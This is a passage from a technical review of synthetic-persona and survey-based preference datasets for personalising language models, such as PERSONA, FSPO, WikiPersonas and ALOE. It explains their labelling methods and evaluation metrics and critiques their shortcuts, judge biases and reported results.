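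The error measure is based on GLOBE, an earlier study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE gives each society a score from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and future orientation. The trained model responds to 100 dilemmas per dimension, and a language-model judge, GPT-5 Mini, scores each response on the same scale. If $\hat{\mu}_d$ is the model's average score on dimension $d$ and $\mu_d$ is India's published score, the mean absolute error is

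$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\left|\hat{\mu}_d - \mu_d\right|$$

| Training data for India | Mean absolute error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| PersonaHub, about 5,000 pairs | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| PLURAL, about 5,000 pairs | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| PLURAL, all pairs for India | 0.943 | 27.7% |

With the same amount of data, survey answers reduced the error more than twice as much as PersonaHub's personas did. The best model's scores still differ from India's by an average of nearly one point per dimension.

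The model was tested on GLOBE, whose questions, respondents and dimensions differ from those of the training survey, so it could not do well by memorising survey items. GLOBE is an imperfect target, however, because its respondents are middle managers, who don't represent a whole country.

The comparison with PersonaHub also has problems, even though it used equal numbers of pairs. The researchers found Indian personas by searching for "india", which also matches "Indiana". A bigger problem is that every PLURAL pair begins with a survey question about values, while a PersonaHub pair begins with a short description, often of someone's job, so the requests generated from it may have had little to do with values. PLURAL's advantage could therefore come partly from the subjects of its questions, not just from the real answers. A better test would compare the real answers with ones a language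 model invented for the same survey questions.

India is also a fairly easy case. Agarwal and colleagues note that Brazil is a stricter test because it lies further from the global average, so a model can't improve there simply by becoming more average. They trained a separate model for each of five countries, which reduced the error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). But the differences between the five models were only 18% as large as those between the countries' real profiles, so part of the gain for India may be a general shift away from the original model's answers.

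The researchers also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values in their country. The evaluators chose the trained model's answer over the original model's with a probability of 66%. The researchers also asked which answer better fitted the evaluator's own values, but reported only the country results because the sample was too small to represent national opinion. One Japanese evaluator said that society there emphasises harmony and unity, while they cared more about individual expression.

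### Correct proportions, unknown tastes

A personalised model should follow the individual evaluator's view, even where it differs from the national average. A pool of personas can reproduce group averages perfectly and still misrepresent individuals' views.

Suppose 60% of a demographic group prefers answer A and 40% prefers answer B. A simulation gives its personas the same preferences in the same proportions, but at random. The distribution for the group is then exactly right. Yet if each persona represents a particular real person, it will agree with that person in only

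$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

of cases, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Having every persona choose A would raise the agreement to 60%, but the simulated group would then be unanimous.

The personas in a synthetic dataset usually have no real counterparts whose preferences they could match. Their tastes still need to vary within each group about as much as real people's do. Each persona's tastes should also be coherent, so that a model can learn to predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. Matching demographic proportions guarantees neither property. Castricato and colleagues note that individual values can influence preferences more than group attributes do.

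PERSONA's random quirks add variety, but knowing that a user gardens doesn't help much in predicting whether they want a long answer. GPT-4 was even told, when adapting answers to the personas, that each of them prefers short ones. The pool therefore has a realistic mix of ages and races but no variation in preferred answer length.

*MetaPersona* (2026) tries to strengthen the link between demographics and attitudes. It chooses traits relevant to a task and assigns them to personas using relationships from published social science. This method relies less on a language model's predictions, but the relationships are still averages over groups, and two people with the same demographics can differ widely.

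### Personas from what people do

People's posts, purchases and reviews contain more evidence about them as individuals. In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) based personas on posts from the social network Bluesky. They collected about 170 million posts from 650,000 users, leaving out users with fewer than 100 or more than 1,000 posts in two years. They randomly sampled about 3,000 of these users and removed handles, links and contact details. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, then turned each user's posts into a first-person life story.

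To evaluate the personas, the researchers matched them by demographics to respondents in the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's series of opinion surveys. Language models then answered the survey questions as each persona. The researchers compared the simulated and real distributions of answers using the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move between answer options, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The main comparison was with Anthology, a collection of life stories that the larger model Llama 3 70B had written without data from real individuals.

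The two collections tied at 0.35 on one survey, and Synthia did better on the other, at 0.38 against 0.43 (lower is better). The reference values for real respondents were 0.06 and 0.08, so grounding personas in posts brought them only slightly closer to real respondents.

Synthia's clearer advantage is consistency. A language-model judge found contradictions in 18% of its personas and in 63% of Anthology's. One Anthology narrator recalls *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins* coming out around the same time, although they were released 30 years apart. The judge agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is large.

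A model can still invent details when it works from real posts. Even when Gemma was given more than 200 posts, about a quarter of the claims in a persona had no support in them. Rahimzadeh and colleagues advise against treating a persona as a faithful reconstruction of any individual. They note that interviews with real people can produce more realistic personas but are expensive and hard to scale.

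Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, tested whether behaviour in one setting helps to predict opinions in another. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to a survey. For each person, the model wrote a persona and guessed demographic details such as age and party. The researchers then used 30 matching personas to predict how a demographic group would answer questions from a different survey. If $U$ is the group's real distribution over the answer options and $S$ the simulated one, the error is the total variation distance:

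$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x}\left|U(x) - S(x)\right|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The table gives results for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion.

| What the model knew about the respondents | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.169 |
| That they live in the United States | 0.160 |
| One demographic attribute, such as being male | 0.151 |
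| Personas that Claude invented for the group | 0.160 |
| Personas from film reviews | 0.169 |
| Personas from shopping histories | 0.163 |
| Personas from another opinion survey | 0.167 |
| The same personas, sorted by true demographics | 0.154 |

Personas from film reviews were no better than no information, and none of the personas beat a single demographic attribute. Results on four other surveys were mixed, but personas from outside sources still rarely did better. One cause was wrong guesses about demographics, which could put a woman's persona in a group of men. Sorting personas by their true demographics consistently reduced the error, and on some of the other surveys the sorted personas beat the single attribute.

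Personas did better when the behaviour came from the same survey. Lee and colleagues wrote personas from part of each respondent's answers to the General Social Survey, added the person's true demographics, and predicted answers to the remaining questions. These personas gave better predictions than the single attribute once they drew on at least 40% of the questions. With 80%, their error was lower in all three random splits of the questions, averaging 0.134 against 0.149 for the single attribute.

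Behavioural data therefore improves predictions mainly when the behaviour closely resembles what is being predicted, and even then the gain here was only about 10%. Lee and colleagues also measured accuracy for groups, so their results don't show how often a persona would make the same choice as the person it was based on. For predicting which chatbot answers a user prefers, the closest behaviour would be the user's earlier choices between such answers. Building personas from those choices would require records like PRISM's, which are expensive to collect.

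## Turning a persona into labelled preference pairs

A persona has no record of earlier choices, so the builder of a synthetic dataset has to supply them, in one of two main ways. In labelling by construction, a language model writes one answer without the persona and another tailored to it, and a program marks the tailored answer as preferred. In labelling by judgement, models write both answers, then a language-model judge reads the persona and chooses between them.

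### Writing the preferred answer to order

To build PERSONA, Castricato and colleagues started with PRISM's prompts, removed those with no question mark or fewer than five words, and had GPT-4 discard questions unlikely to divide opinion. This left 3,868 prompts, of which they reserved 868 for testing. A program then matched prompts with personas at random. Random matching prevents a model from learning to guess people's opinions from the subjects they raise, which it could do with PRISM's data because participants picked their own topics.

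For each prompt and persona, the procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4 answers the prompt without seeing the persona.
2. GPT-4 reads the persona and explains which parts of the answer would and wouldn't appeal to that person.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the answer to follow this critique.
4. The program records the rewrite as preferred and the original as rejected.

Each persona has 150 pairs on the ordinary prompts (100 for training and 50 for testing) and another 50 test pairs on the reserved prompts. With 1,586 personas, that makes 317,200 pairs.

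Castricato and colleagues chose this method because widely used models tend to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. A persona might have no reason to prefer one such answer over another, whereas a rewrite guarantees some difference.

The method assumes that the persona's holder would always prefer the rewrite. When GPT-4 played the persona and compared the two answers, it chose the rewrite 96% of the time. At that rate, it would disagree with about 12,700 of the dataset's labels. Its agreement with the other labels is weak evidence that they are correct, because GPT-4 also wrote the tailored answers. A rewrite based on a critique may also simply be better, in which case GPT-4 would choose it whatever the persona. Giving GPT-4 somebody else's persona would test this. If it still chose the rewrite 96% of the time, the rewriting would have improved the answers without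 personalising them.

### Shortcuts in constructed pairs

In PERSONA, only the preferred answer comes from a model that has seen the persona. Any systematic difference between answers written with and without the persona therefore predicts the label, even if it is unrelated to the persona's tastes.

The persona's own details are one such difference. Suppose a keen gardener asks how to judge whether a news story is true, and the rewrite compares checking sources to pulling up weeds. A model trained on many pairs like this could learn to repeat facts from the persona, and so use gardening metaphors when the gardener asks about tax or back pain.

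To prevent this, the rewriting prompt forbids references to the persona's exact attributes and instructs GPT-4 to stay "subtle and indirect". Such instructions may not be enough. In a related test, Castricato and colleagues gave models the persona and had them answer questions, and a GPT-4o judge rated about a third of the answers unsubtle. The test used new answers rather than the dataset's rewrites, so the share among the rewrites could differ.

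Length is an even simpler shortcut, because the prompt also includes an instruction to make every rewrite shorter than the original. If GPT-4 always did so, a program could label the whole dataset correctly by counting words, without using the personas.

More generally, the untailored answer loses every time. Each ordinary prompt goes to about 79 personas on average, and all of them reject an untailored answer to it. The dataset never contains one pair of answers with opposite labels from two users, like the museum and the bar crawl in FSPO. A reward model that can recognise a rewrite could therefore ignore the user and assign

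$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } y \text{ is a rewrite} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is an original} \end{cases}$$

Its loss on every pair would be $-\log\sigma(c)$, which is about 0.007 at $c = 5$ and approaches zero as $c$ grows. This loss does not depend on $u$, so low loss on these pairs does not prove that a model has learned anything about individuals.

One remedy would be to compare two personas' rewrites of an answer to the same prompt, which the dataset already contains. Each rewrite would be preferred for its own persona and rejected for the other. Both would be short, which would remove the length shortcut, but a model could still score well by matching words in the answer to words in the persona, so the incentive to echo would remain. PLURAL, the survey-based dataset, offers a partial remedy because its model is given the respondent's views when writing both replies.

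### Having a judge compare the answers

Singh and colleagues label preference pairs by judgement for FSPO. Their largest group of users is the 1,500 personas in Roleplay, a task that covers general questions. Each combination of age, gender and place has 30 personas.

The judge, GPT-4o, receives the persona, a question and two answers labelled "m" and "M", and replies with one letter. Singh and colleagues also tried asking for a separate score for each answer, but found the scores noisy and inaccurate.

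Language-model judges can favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To filter out this order bias, the program submits each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and keeps the pair only if the same answer wins both times.

The filter works perfectly against a judge that always picks whatever comes first, since its two verdicts then contradict each other. It works less well against a judge that guesses. If the judge picks answer A with probability $p$ regardless of order, the pair survives with probability

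$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If the judge guesses at random, $p = 0.5$ and half of the pairs pass the filter with arbitrary labels. The filter also doesn't catch biases unrelated to position. A judge that favours polite answers will choose the polite one in both orders, regardless of the persona.

Using a judge to label pairs of answers avoids PERSONA's main problem, because the judge can label the same pair for many users and either answer can win. Singh and colleagues measured how often pairs of users disagreed and regenerated data where disagreement was too high. They wanted users to share some tastes so that a model could apply what it learned from one user to another.

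### Viewpoints before answers

A judge can find a preference only if the two answers differ in a way that matters to the user. For two smaller tasks, Singh and colleagues had models write each answer for a randomly chosen persona. Roleplay's original personas contained so little information that the answers came out similar, so the researchers added a step in which a model first lists several viewpoints on the question and then answers it from each one separately.

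For "How can I learn to cook a delicious meal?", the viewpoints might be watching online videos, using a recipe book or taking a class. For a question about seeing Europe cheaply, they include the viewpoints of a student backpacker, a family with children and an environmentally conscious traveller.

To measure the effect, the researchers took 100 Roleplay prompts with ten answers each and calculated how similar the answers' embeddings were, as ALOE's filter does for profiles.

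| How the models wrote the answers | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, little randomness | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, more randomness | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, for random personas | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, from different viewpoints | 0.78 |
| Several models, from different viewpoints | 0.71 |

Making the model choose its words more randomly barely reduced similarity. Most of the drop from 0.96 to 0.71 came from the viewpoints, which lowered similarity to 0.78 with a single model. Using several models accounts for the rest.

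The measure compares meaning, so it shows that the answers recommend different things. It shows little about whether they differ in tone, length or directness, and a list of viewpoints may not vary these qualities. If every answer in a dataset is equally chatty, a model can't learn from it that some users dislike chattiness.

Many of the viewpoints also describe types of people, such as a fitness enthusiast who wants a high-protein breakfast. If the persona mentions the gym, the judge can easily match the two. This resembles the echo problem in PERSONA, but here the opposing answer also expresses a viewpoint, so the judge can prefer it for a different persona.

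### Repairing an underspecified persona

Even when the two answers are distinct, the persona may be underspecified for that pair, meaning it has too little information for the judge to choose between them. The judge must still pick one, and its picks can conflict across pairs. Singh and colleagues describe a user who prefers vegan cake recipes in one pair and a steakhouse for date night in another.

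A longer persona does not necessarily prevent this, since many of its details may be irrelevant to the question. In one of Castricato and colleagues' tests, models first summarised the parts of a persona that mattered to the question. They most often left out age or lifestyle.

FSPO repairs personas with the following loop:

1. GPT-4o reads the persona and a pair of answers. If the persona settles the choice, it labels the pair.
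2. If not, GPT-4o picks an answer at random and adds text to the persona that would lead a later judge to the same choice.
3. The program moves to the next pair with the longer persona.
4. When the persona is complete, the judge labels all of that user's pairs again, in both orders.

The following example is invented. The original persona is "A 41-year-old man from Canada who coaches a youth hockey team."

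| Question | Answer A | Answer B | Result | Text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which boots should I buy for winter? | Lined leather boots | Synthetic boots | A, because leather suits long hours at the rink | None |
| What cake should I make for my birthday? | Vegan chocolate cake | Sponge with buttercream | Not settled; A at random | "He avoids animal products." |
| Where should I take my wife for dinner? | A steakhouse | A restaurant known for lentil stews | B, because of the added text | None |

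The added sentence makes the second and third choices consistent, but the first now looks wrong, since a man who avoids animal products probably wouldn't buy leather boots. Step 4 corrects this by relabelling the pair with the finished persona.

An addition can affect many later questions. In Singh and colleagues' example of the 22-year-old woman, the two routes into digital marketing were freelancing for small businesses and building a personal website. The addition covers both hands-on experience and connecting with local communities, so it could also determine the answers to questions about volunteering or where to shop.

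To test the repair, the researchers had GPT-4o label the same pairs ten times, with some randomness in its replies, and calculated the entropy of the labels. If $p$ is the share of labels that favour answer A, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The entropy of the labels is 0 when they all agree and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when they split evenly. Repair reduced the average entropy from 0.64 nats to 0.13.

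The starting value of 0.64 is what ten tosses of a fair coin give on average by this formula. It is slightly below the maximum because most runs don't split exactly five to five. If Singh and colleagues calculated the entropy separately for each pair, the original labels were about as random as coin tosses. A value of 0.13 would result if six pairs in ten had unanimous labels and the other four each had one dissenting label.

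The fall in entropy is therefore a large gain in consistency, though the paper leaves open how far it extends. If the test used the same pairs that GPT-4o had used to repair the personas, low entropy is almost guaranteed, and new pairs would be a harder test.

A label can be consistent without following clearly from the persona. One published persona is a 46-year-old journalist who likes learning new skills and is interested in sustainable practices. Given a request for a family-night film, the judge preferred an independent comedy from New Zealand to a documentary about trees. The persona also mentions variety and innovative experiences, which may have favoured the comedy, but a human reader could easily defend the documentary.

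### Random choices and stereotypes

If a language model writes the personas and labels the pairs, it could give the users whatever tastes it associates with their age, gender and country. Singh and colleagues argue that the random picks prevent this. There are $2^N$ patterns of choices across $N$ pairs, and a persona could get any of them, including patterns the model would never have proposed.

The reply is partly right, because random picks produce users who break stereotypes. In the worked example, nothing about hockey coaches suggests a vegan diet, and a model relying on its associations would probably have chosen buttercream.

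However, GPT-4o picks at random only when it treats the persona as insufficient. When it treats age or gender as decisive, it labels the pair using associations with that trait. In discussing the cooking question, Singh and colleagues suggest that online videos suit younger people and that recipe books may suit older ones. A 70-year-old persona could therefore get the recipe book without any random pick.

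The picks may not be very random either, since GPT-4o makes them instead of a random number generator. The paper prints three finished personas to show their variety: an Asian artist aged 51, a Swiss financial analyst aged 56 and an African environmental activist aged 23. All three value nature or sustainability, and the artist and the analyst both like films about social issues. Three examples can't establish a bias, but random picks should also produce many personas who prefer the cheap flight and the action film.

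Suppose, though, that every pick were perfectly random. The choices would then be independent, and a user's first $N$ choices would reveal nothing about the next one:

$$P(c_{N+1} = A \mid c_1, \dots, c_N) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A personalised model would have nothing to learn from such a user. FSPO's users are predictable only because the text added after one pick influences later labels.

Some of these influences are logical, as when avoiding animal products rules out a steakhouse. Others depend on what GPT-4o associates with a phrase. If it associates liking hands-on experiences with liking farmers' markets, the two tastes will go together throughout the dataset. So although random picks remove stereotypes from single choices, those stereotypes can return in the connections between choices.

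Real people's tastes are correlated too, but only data from people can show how. If $c_i$ is a user's choice on pair $i$, coded as +1 for answer A and −1 for answer B, then the average of $c_i c_j$ across users measures how strongly the choices on pairs $i$ and $j$ go together. Independent random picks give an average of 0. A sample of people would give some positive and some negative averages, and a realistic dataset should reproduce them. No step in FSPO's pipeline compares its simulated choices with people's in this way.

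A large $2^N$ does not help either. Twenty pairs already allow more than a million patterns, and 1,500 personas can cover at most 0.15% of them. The dataset's usefulness for training depends on which patterns it contains and whether they resemble those of real users.

### Fifty famous people

Another way to avoid thin personas is to choose people language models already have plenty of information about. Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) built *WikiPersonas*, a dataset based on 50 celebrities. They chose 11 subjects on which people differ, such as diet, religion and sport, and had GPT-4 name a well-known person for each position. For instance, Bernie Sanders represents liberal politics and LeBron James represents basketball.

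GPT-4 then wrote 100 questions that each person might ask an AI assistant and 100 shared questions for each subject, on which its representatives would probably want different answers. Tang and colleagues criticise PERSONA's rewriting because information about the user can have too much influence on an answer. In their own dataset, the model that writes the answers knows nothing about the user:

1. Zephyr, a small open model, considers how different users might want the question answered and writes 50 candidate answers.
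2. A general-purpose reward model scores the candidates, and a program keeps the 20 whose scores lie closest together.
3. The program sorts these 20 into four groups by meaning and takes one answer from each.
4. GPT-4 judges the four answers on the celebrity's behalf in a knockout tournament, and the winner becomes the preferred answer.

The second step makes it harder to predict the winner from general quality, because all four answers appeal about equally to an average user. Using GPT-4 cost about $500 for roughly 10,000 pairs, or five cents a pair. PRISM's participants earned far more than that for each message whose answers they rated.

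The two kinds of question also allow a test for shortcuts. Tang and colleagues trained separate models for ten of the celebrities and tested each on the other nine. On the personal questions, training on one celebrity improved predictions for the others, so the preferred answers must share something that has little to do with the individual. On the shared questions, where one celebrity's preferred answer can be another's rejected one, the improvement did not carry over. This is good evidence that a dataset needs users who disagree about the same answers.

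GPT-4's labels for the professors of artificial intelligence were biased towards longer answers. Tang and colleagues suspect this reflects an assumption that professors want as much detail as possible. A celebrity's public record can also be out of date. For example, Ellen DeGeneres represents veganism in the dataset, although she is no longer vegan.

Nine friends of the researchers checked the labels by judging ten pairs for each of five celebrities, with two people per celebrity. They agreed with GPT-4 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement ranged from 70% for Joe Biden and Ellen DeGeneres to 95% for Donald Trump. With only 100 judgements, the average could easily be off by several points.

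The instructions may have raised agreement, because annotators had to assume that people like answers that support their own views and ignore the possibility that someone might want to read the opposing case, as real users sometimes do. None of the 50 celebrities labelled any pairs, so the check can't show what they would have preferred. Tang and colleagues propose collecting such labels in future work and don't claim that their personas represent the real people faithfully.

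### Agreement about a description

Castricato and colleagues ran a larger check of the same kind. They recruited 80 people through Prolific and assigned four to each of 20 personas. For each of ten questions, participants chose the answer their persona would prefer and explained why. The researchers kept one participant per persona in reserve and compared the majority choice of the other three with the choices of language models playing the same persona.

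They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from chance alone, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For GPT-4, kappa was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which corresponds to agreement on 80–90% of questions if both answers are equally popular and chance agreement is therefore 50%. The paper is inconsistent about the other models. It presents GPT-4's result as a success but also states that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did.

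The participants were imitating the personas and were told to ignore their own preferences. The test therefore measures whether people and models interpret a description in the same way, and stereotypes they share count as agreement. If both assume that a retired accountant wants cautious financial advice, kappa rises, even if many retired accountants would prefer something bolder.

A stricter test gives a judge a description of a real person and compares the judge's choices with that person's own. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran this test in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, found low agreement, and identified sparse personas as a major cause. People choosing on someone else's behalf were about as accurate as the language models, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from information missing from the personas.

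Judges have improved since 2024, but that difficulty should persist because people who fit the same description can prefer different answers. PRISM includes a survey but has the same problem. Singh and colleagues thought it contained too little information about each participant for a judge to assess newly generated answers.

FSPO's solution works only for invented users. A pipeline can randomly assign a fictional hockey coach a preference for avoiding animal products. For a real person, the missing fact is already true or false, and the only reliable way to learn it is to ask them or observe what they do.

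Dong and colleagues instead had the judge state how certain it was. When it was highly certain, it was right about 80% of the time, more often than human judges choosing for somebody else. Keeping only these pairs would remove many bad labels from a dataset, but about one in five of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

A judge is most certain when a description strongly suggests one answer, so its confident mistakes probably fall mostly on people whose tastes don't fit their description. Discarding the uncertain pairs would also remove many questions on which people with similar descriptions differ. The dataset would then contain mostly preferences that a model could have guessed from the persona.

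## Simulated conversations that reveal a persona turn by turn

Each pair in PERSONA, FSPO and WikiPersonas contains two responses to a single question. One question usually reveals little about the person asking it, so a model trained on these pairs needs other information about the user, such as a persona or a list of earlier choices. Wu and colleagues designed ALOE for assistants that meet a new user and have neither. Its simulated users reveal their personas gradually over a conversation, with a preference pair at every turn, and the model in training sees only the conversation.

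### Four roles for GPT-4o

Wu and colleagues describe four cooperating language models, but GPT-4o fills all four roles, with a different prompt for each. Every turn has five steps:

1. The role-player reads the full persona and writes the user's next message.
2. The extractor reads the conversation and the full persona, and copies out the parts of the persona that the user has revealed so far.
3. The preferred writer receives the message and this extract, and writes an answer tailored to what the extract suggests about the user's tastes.
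4. The rejected writer answers the same message without the extract.
5. A program picks one of the two answers at random, and the role-player responds to it in the next turn.

Each conversation runs for up to ten turns. Wu and colleagues generated more than 3,000 conversations from their persona pool, which gives roughly 30,000 pairs if most run to full length.

The role-player is instructed to reveal only part of the profile at a time and to treat the chatbot as a friend, so that the role-player doesn't always ask for advice. The conversations are therefore closer to small talk than to the questions in PERSONA.

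The extractor solves a problem that PERSONA's method would have here. GPT-4 saw the whole persona when it wrote PERSONA's preferred answers, and a model that sees only the conversation could not learn to write such answers except by guessing. ALOE's preferred answers should use only what the conversation reveals about the user. But the extractor also sees the full persona, so it could infer more from a hint than the conversation supports. Its prompt therefore tells it to judge conservatively and to write "None" when no personality traits are evident.

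### A two-turn example

In this invented example, the user is a chemistry teacher who is restoring a canal boat, has a teenage son and keeps a greyhound. Her personality text describes her as dry-humoured and impatient.

| Step | Turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | She spent all Saturday scraping rust off a boat and is far too pleased about it | She already has a primer. Her son has promised to do the painting, and she'll believe it when she sees it |
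| Extract | Is restoring a boat; personality: none | Is restoring a boat, has a son; dry-humoured |
| Preferred answer | Congratulates her and asks what the boat will look like when it's finished | Jokes that the rust may be back before he finds a brush |
| Rejected answer | Congratulates her and lists ways to keep rust away | Calls painting a lovely way to bond and suggests agreeing on a date |
| Random pick | Rejected answer | Preferred answer |

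The two turns produce two preference pairs. Her job and her greyhound haven't come up, so neither preferred answer can mention them. Her second message begins with primer because the program happened to continue the conversation from the advice about rust.

Wu and colleagues call this data tree-structured, since every turn branches into two answers. However, only one branch ever continues, and the other answer never gets a response. A full tree of ten turns would need

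$$2^0 + 2^1 + \dots + 2^9 = 1{,}023$$

user messages, and an ALOE conversation has at most ten. The dataset therefore can't show which answer leads to a better conversation. Asking about the finished boat might have led the teacher to reveal more than the rust advice did, but the pair has its label before she responds to either.

One benefit of the random pick is that the model learns to give a tailored answer even after earlier answers ignored the user. Almost every long conversation includes such answers. By turn 10 the program has made nine picks, and the chance that all nine were preferred answers is 1 in 512.

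As in PERSONA, the tailored answer is always the preferred one, so a model can again learn shortcuts. The preferred writer is prompted to be concise, and the paper describes the rejected writer as receiving only the user's message. If the earlier turns are left out, the rejected writer in the example wouldn't have been given what the son has promised to paint. A model could then do well on the pairs by favoring short answers that fit the earlier conversation, which almost any user would like.

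### Fine-tuning, then DPO

Let $m_i$ be the user's message at turn $i$, $p_i$ the preferred answer, and $s_i$ the answer picked to continue the conversation. Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, which makes the preferred answers more probable by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log P\big(p_i \mid m_1, s_1, \dots, m_{i-1}, s_{i-1}, m_i\big)$$

over the $K$ turns of each conversation. The persona does not appear in the formula. The model has to find any information about the user in the messages.

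To preserve the model's general skills, Wu and colleagues mixed in data from CodeActInstruct, a collection of multi-turn problem-solving examples. They trained on this mixture for three passes, then ran one pass of DPO on the preferred and rejected answers. They set DPO's $\beta$ to 0.9, which keeps the model close to the result of the first stage. At this setting, a reward gap of $\ln 2$ multiplies the odds of the better answer by only about 2.2.

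### The test and its results

GPT-4o plays each of 100 personas in a ten-turn conversation with the model under test. After every answer, GPT-4o also reads the full persona, the latest message and the answer, and scores the answer from 1 to 5. The scoring prompt has three questions: whether the style suits the user's personality, whether the content is relevant to their profile, and whether the answer is human-like, engaging and concise.

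The average score at turn $k$ across the 100 personas is the alignment level, $\text{AL}(k)$. To measure how quickly a model adapts, Wu and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten levels. Its slope, which they call the improvement rate, is

$$b = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{10} (k - 5.5)\,\big(\text{AL}(k) - \overline{\text{AL}}\big)}{82.5}$$

where $\overline{\text{AL}}$ is the average over all turns. A slope of 0.1 corresponds to a rise of 0.9 points between the first turn and the last.

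They trained four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows average scores over the ten turns, including scores for versions fine-tuned on only one kind of answer, without DPO.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on rejected answers | Fine-tuned on preferred answers | Preferred answers, then DPO | Gain from full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 3.81 | 4.16 | 4.57 | 4.76 | 24.9% |
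| Llama 3 8B | 3.42 | 3.80 | 4.16 | 4.18 | 22.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.51 | 3.51 | 3.85 | 4.21 | 19.9% |
| OLMo 7B | 2.89 | 3.31 | 3.69 | 4.65 | 60.9% |

The paper's headline result, 32.0%, is the average of the four models' gains. Without OLMo, the average is 22.4%. The paper's text gives the original Qwen2 an average score of 4.67, but this must be a mistake, since its ten scores average 3.81 and the 32.0% follows only from 3.81.

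DPO's contribution varies widely. It added 26% to OLMo's average after fine-tuning but less than 1% to Llama 3's.

### High scores from the first message

The scores for individual turns don't show the pattern we would expect if the training teaches models to learn about users. In that case, trained and original models should score similarly at first, and the gap should grow as the user reveals more.

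| Model | Turn 1: original | Turn 1: trained | Turn 10: original | Turn 10: trained | Slope: original | Slope: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 2.87 | 4.05 | 4.70 | 4.98 | 0.254 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.38 | 4.06 | 3.46 | 4.29 | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.40 | 3.85 | 3.68 | 4.60 | 0.011 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 7B | 2.55 | 4.23 | 2.82 | 4.88 | 0.002 | 0.084 |

The trained models lead by an average of 1.00 points at turn 1, when they have read a single message, and by 1.04 over all ten turns. Most of their advantage is therefore present from the start.

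Mistral provides the best evidence of adaptation, because its lead grows from 0.45 to 0.92 points and its slope rises from almost zero to 0.095. OLMo's lead also grows. Llama 3's slope after training is only 0.018, which amounts to a rise of 0.16 points over the whole conversation.

Among the untrained models, Qwen2 adapts the most, with its score rising from 2.87 to 4.70 over the conversation. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that it infers users' preferences well. But it may instead start with an impersonal tone and gradually adopt the user's chatty one. The judge's score can't distinguish these explanations because it combines tone and content. Qwen2's slope is lower after training mainly because its score is close to the maximum of 5 after a few turns.

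To correct for this ceiling, Wu and colleagues also calculate the slope after rescaling each model's levels to run from 0 to 1. But rescaling makes small changes look large. Llama 3 rises only 0.23 points from its lowest level to its highest and Qwen2 rises 0.93, yet their normalised slopes are similar, at 0.080 and 0.099.

A first message contains some information about the user, because the role-player picks a topic from the profile and writes in a style that suits the personality. A good model could therefore tailor its first answer to some extent. In *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) removed this information by making every user's first message "Hello".

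They also changed the role-player's prompt. In their own checks, ALOE's version made it hard to get the user to reveal information gradually, and the user stopped behaving consistently after ten turns. Under the new prompt, the user is distant at first, never starts a topic and reveals at most 15% of the profile in any one message. The judge takes the user's role and decides whether they would want to keep chatting. It is supposed to say no if the answer fails any of five criteria, including relevance to the user's interests and needs.

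Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, in live conversations with simulated users. At each turn the model states its current guess at the user's profile, $\hat{P}$, and earns a reward for its overlap with the true profile $P$:

$$R^{\text{profile}} = \frac{2\,|\hat{P} \cap P|}{|\hat{P}| + |P|}$$

If a model names four attributes of a ten-attribute profile and three are correct, its reward is 6/14, or about 0.43. A second reward depends on the quality of the answer.

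The trained model satisfied 62% of the users at turn 1 and 80% at turn 10. Zhao and colleagues put ALOE's complete test set at 74 cases, so 46 simulated users wanted to continue after one answer to "Hello". The judge should have accepted that answer only if it was relevant to the user's interests, but the model had no information about them yet. Perhaps the judge was lenient, or the model had learned a friendly opening that suits nearly everybody. In either case, the model reached more than three quarters of its final score before the user had revealed anything.

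The model averaged 73.4% over the ten turns with both rewards and 66.2% with only the reward for answers, so rewarding it for working out the profile added about seven percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the same small model by fine-tuning and by DPO, following ALOE's recipe. These versions averaged 44.3% and 45.3%, up from 8.0% before training. On 74 further users with different kinds of attributes, both improved until about turn 5 and then declined considerably, while the model trained in live conversations kept improving. This suggests that ALOE's method, which trains on finished conversations, may not teach a model to keep using what it has learned about a user, at least when the model is this small and the user is more reserved.

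### Gains from the rejected answers

Wu and colleagues checked the quality of their preference pairs by fine-tuning models on the rejected answers. All four models scored higher when fine-tuned on the preferred answers instead, which they take as confirmation that these answers are better.

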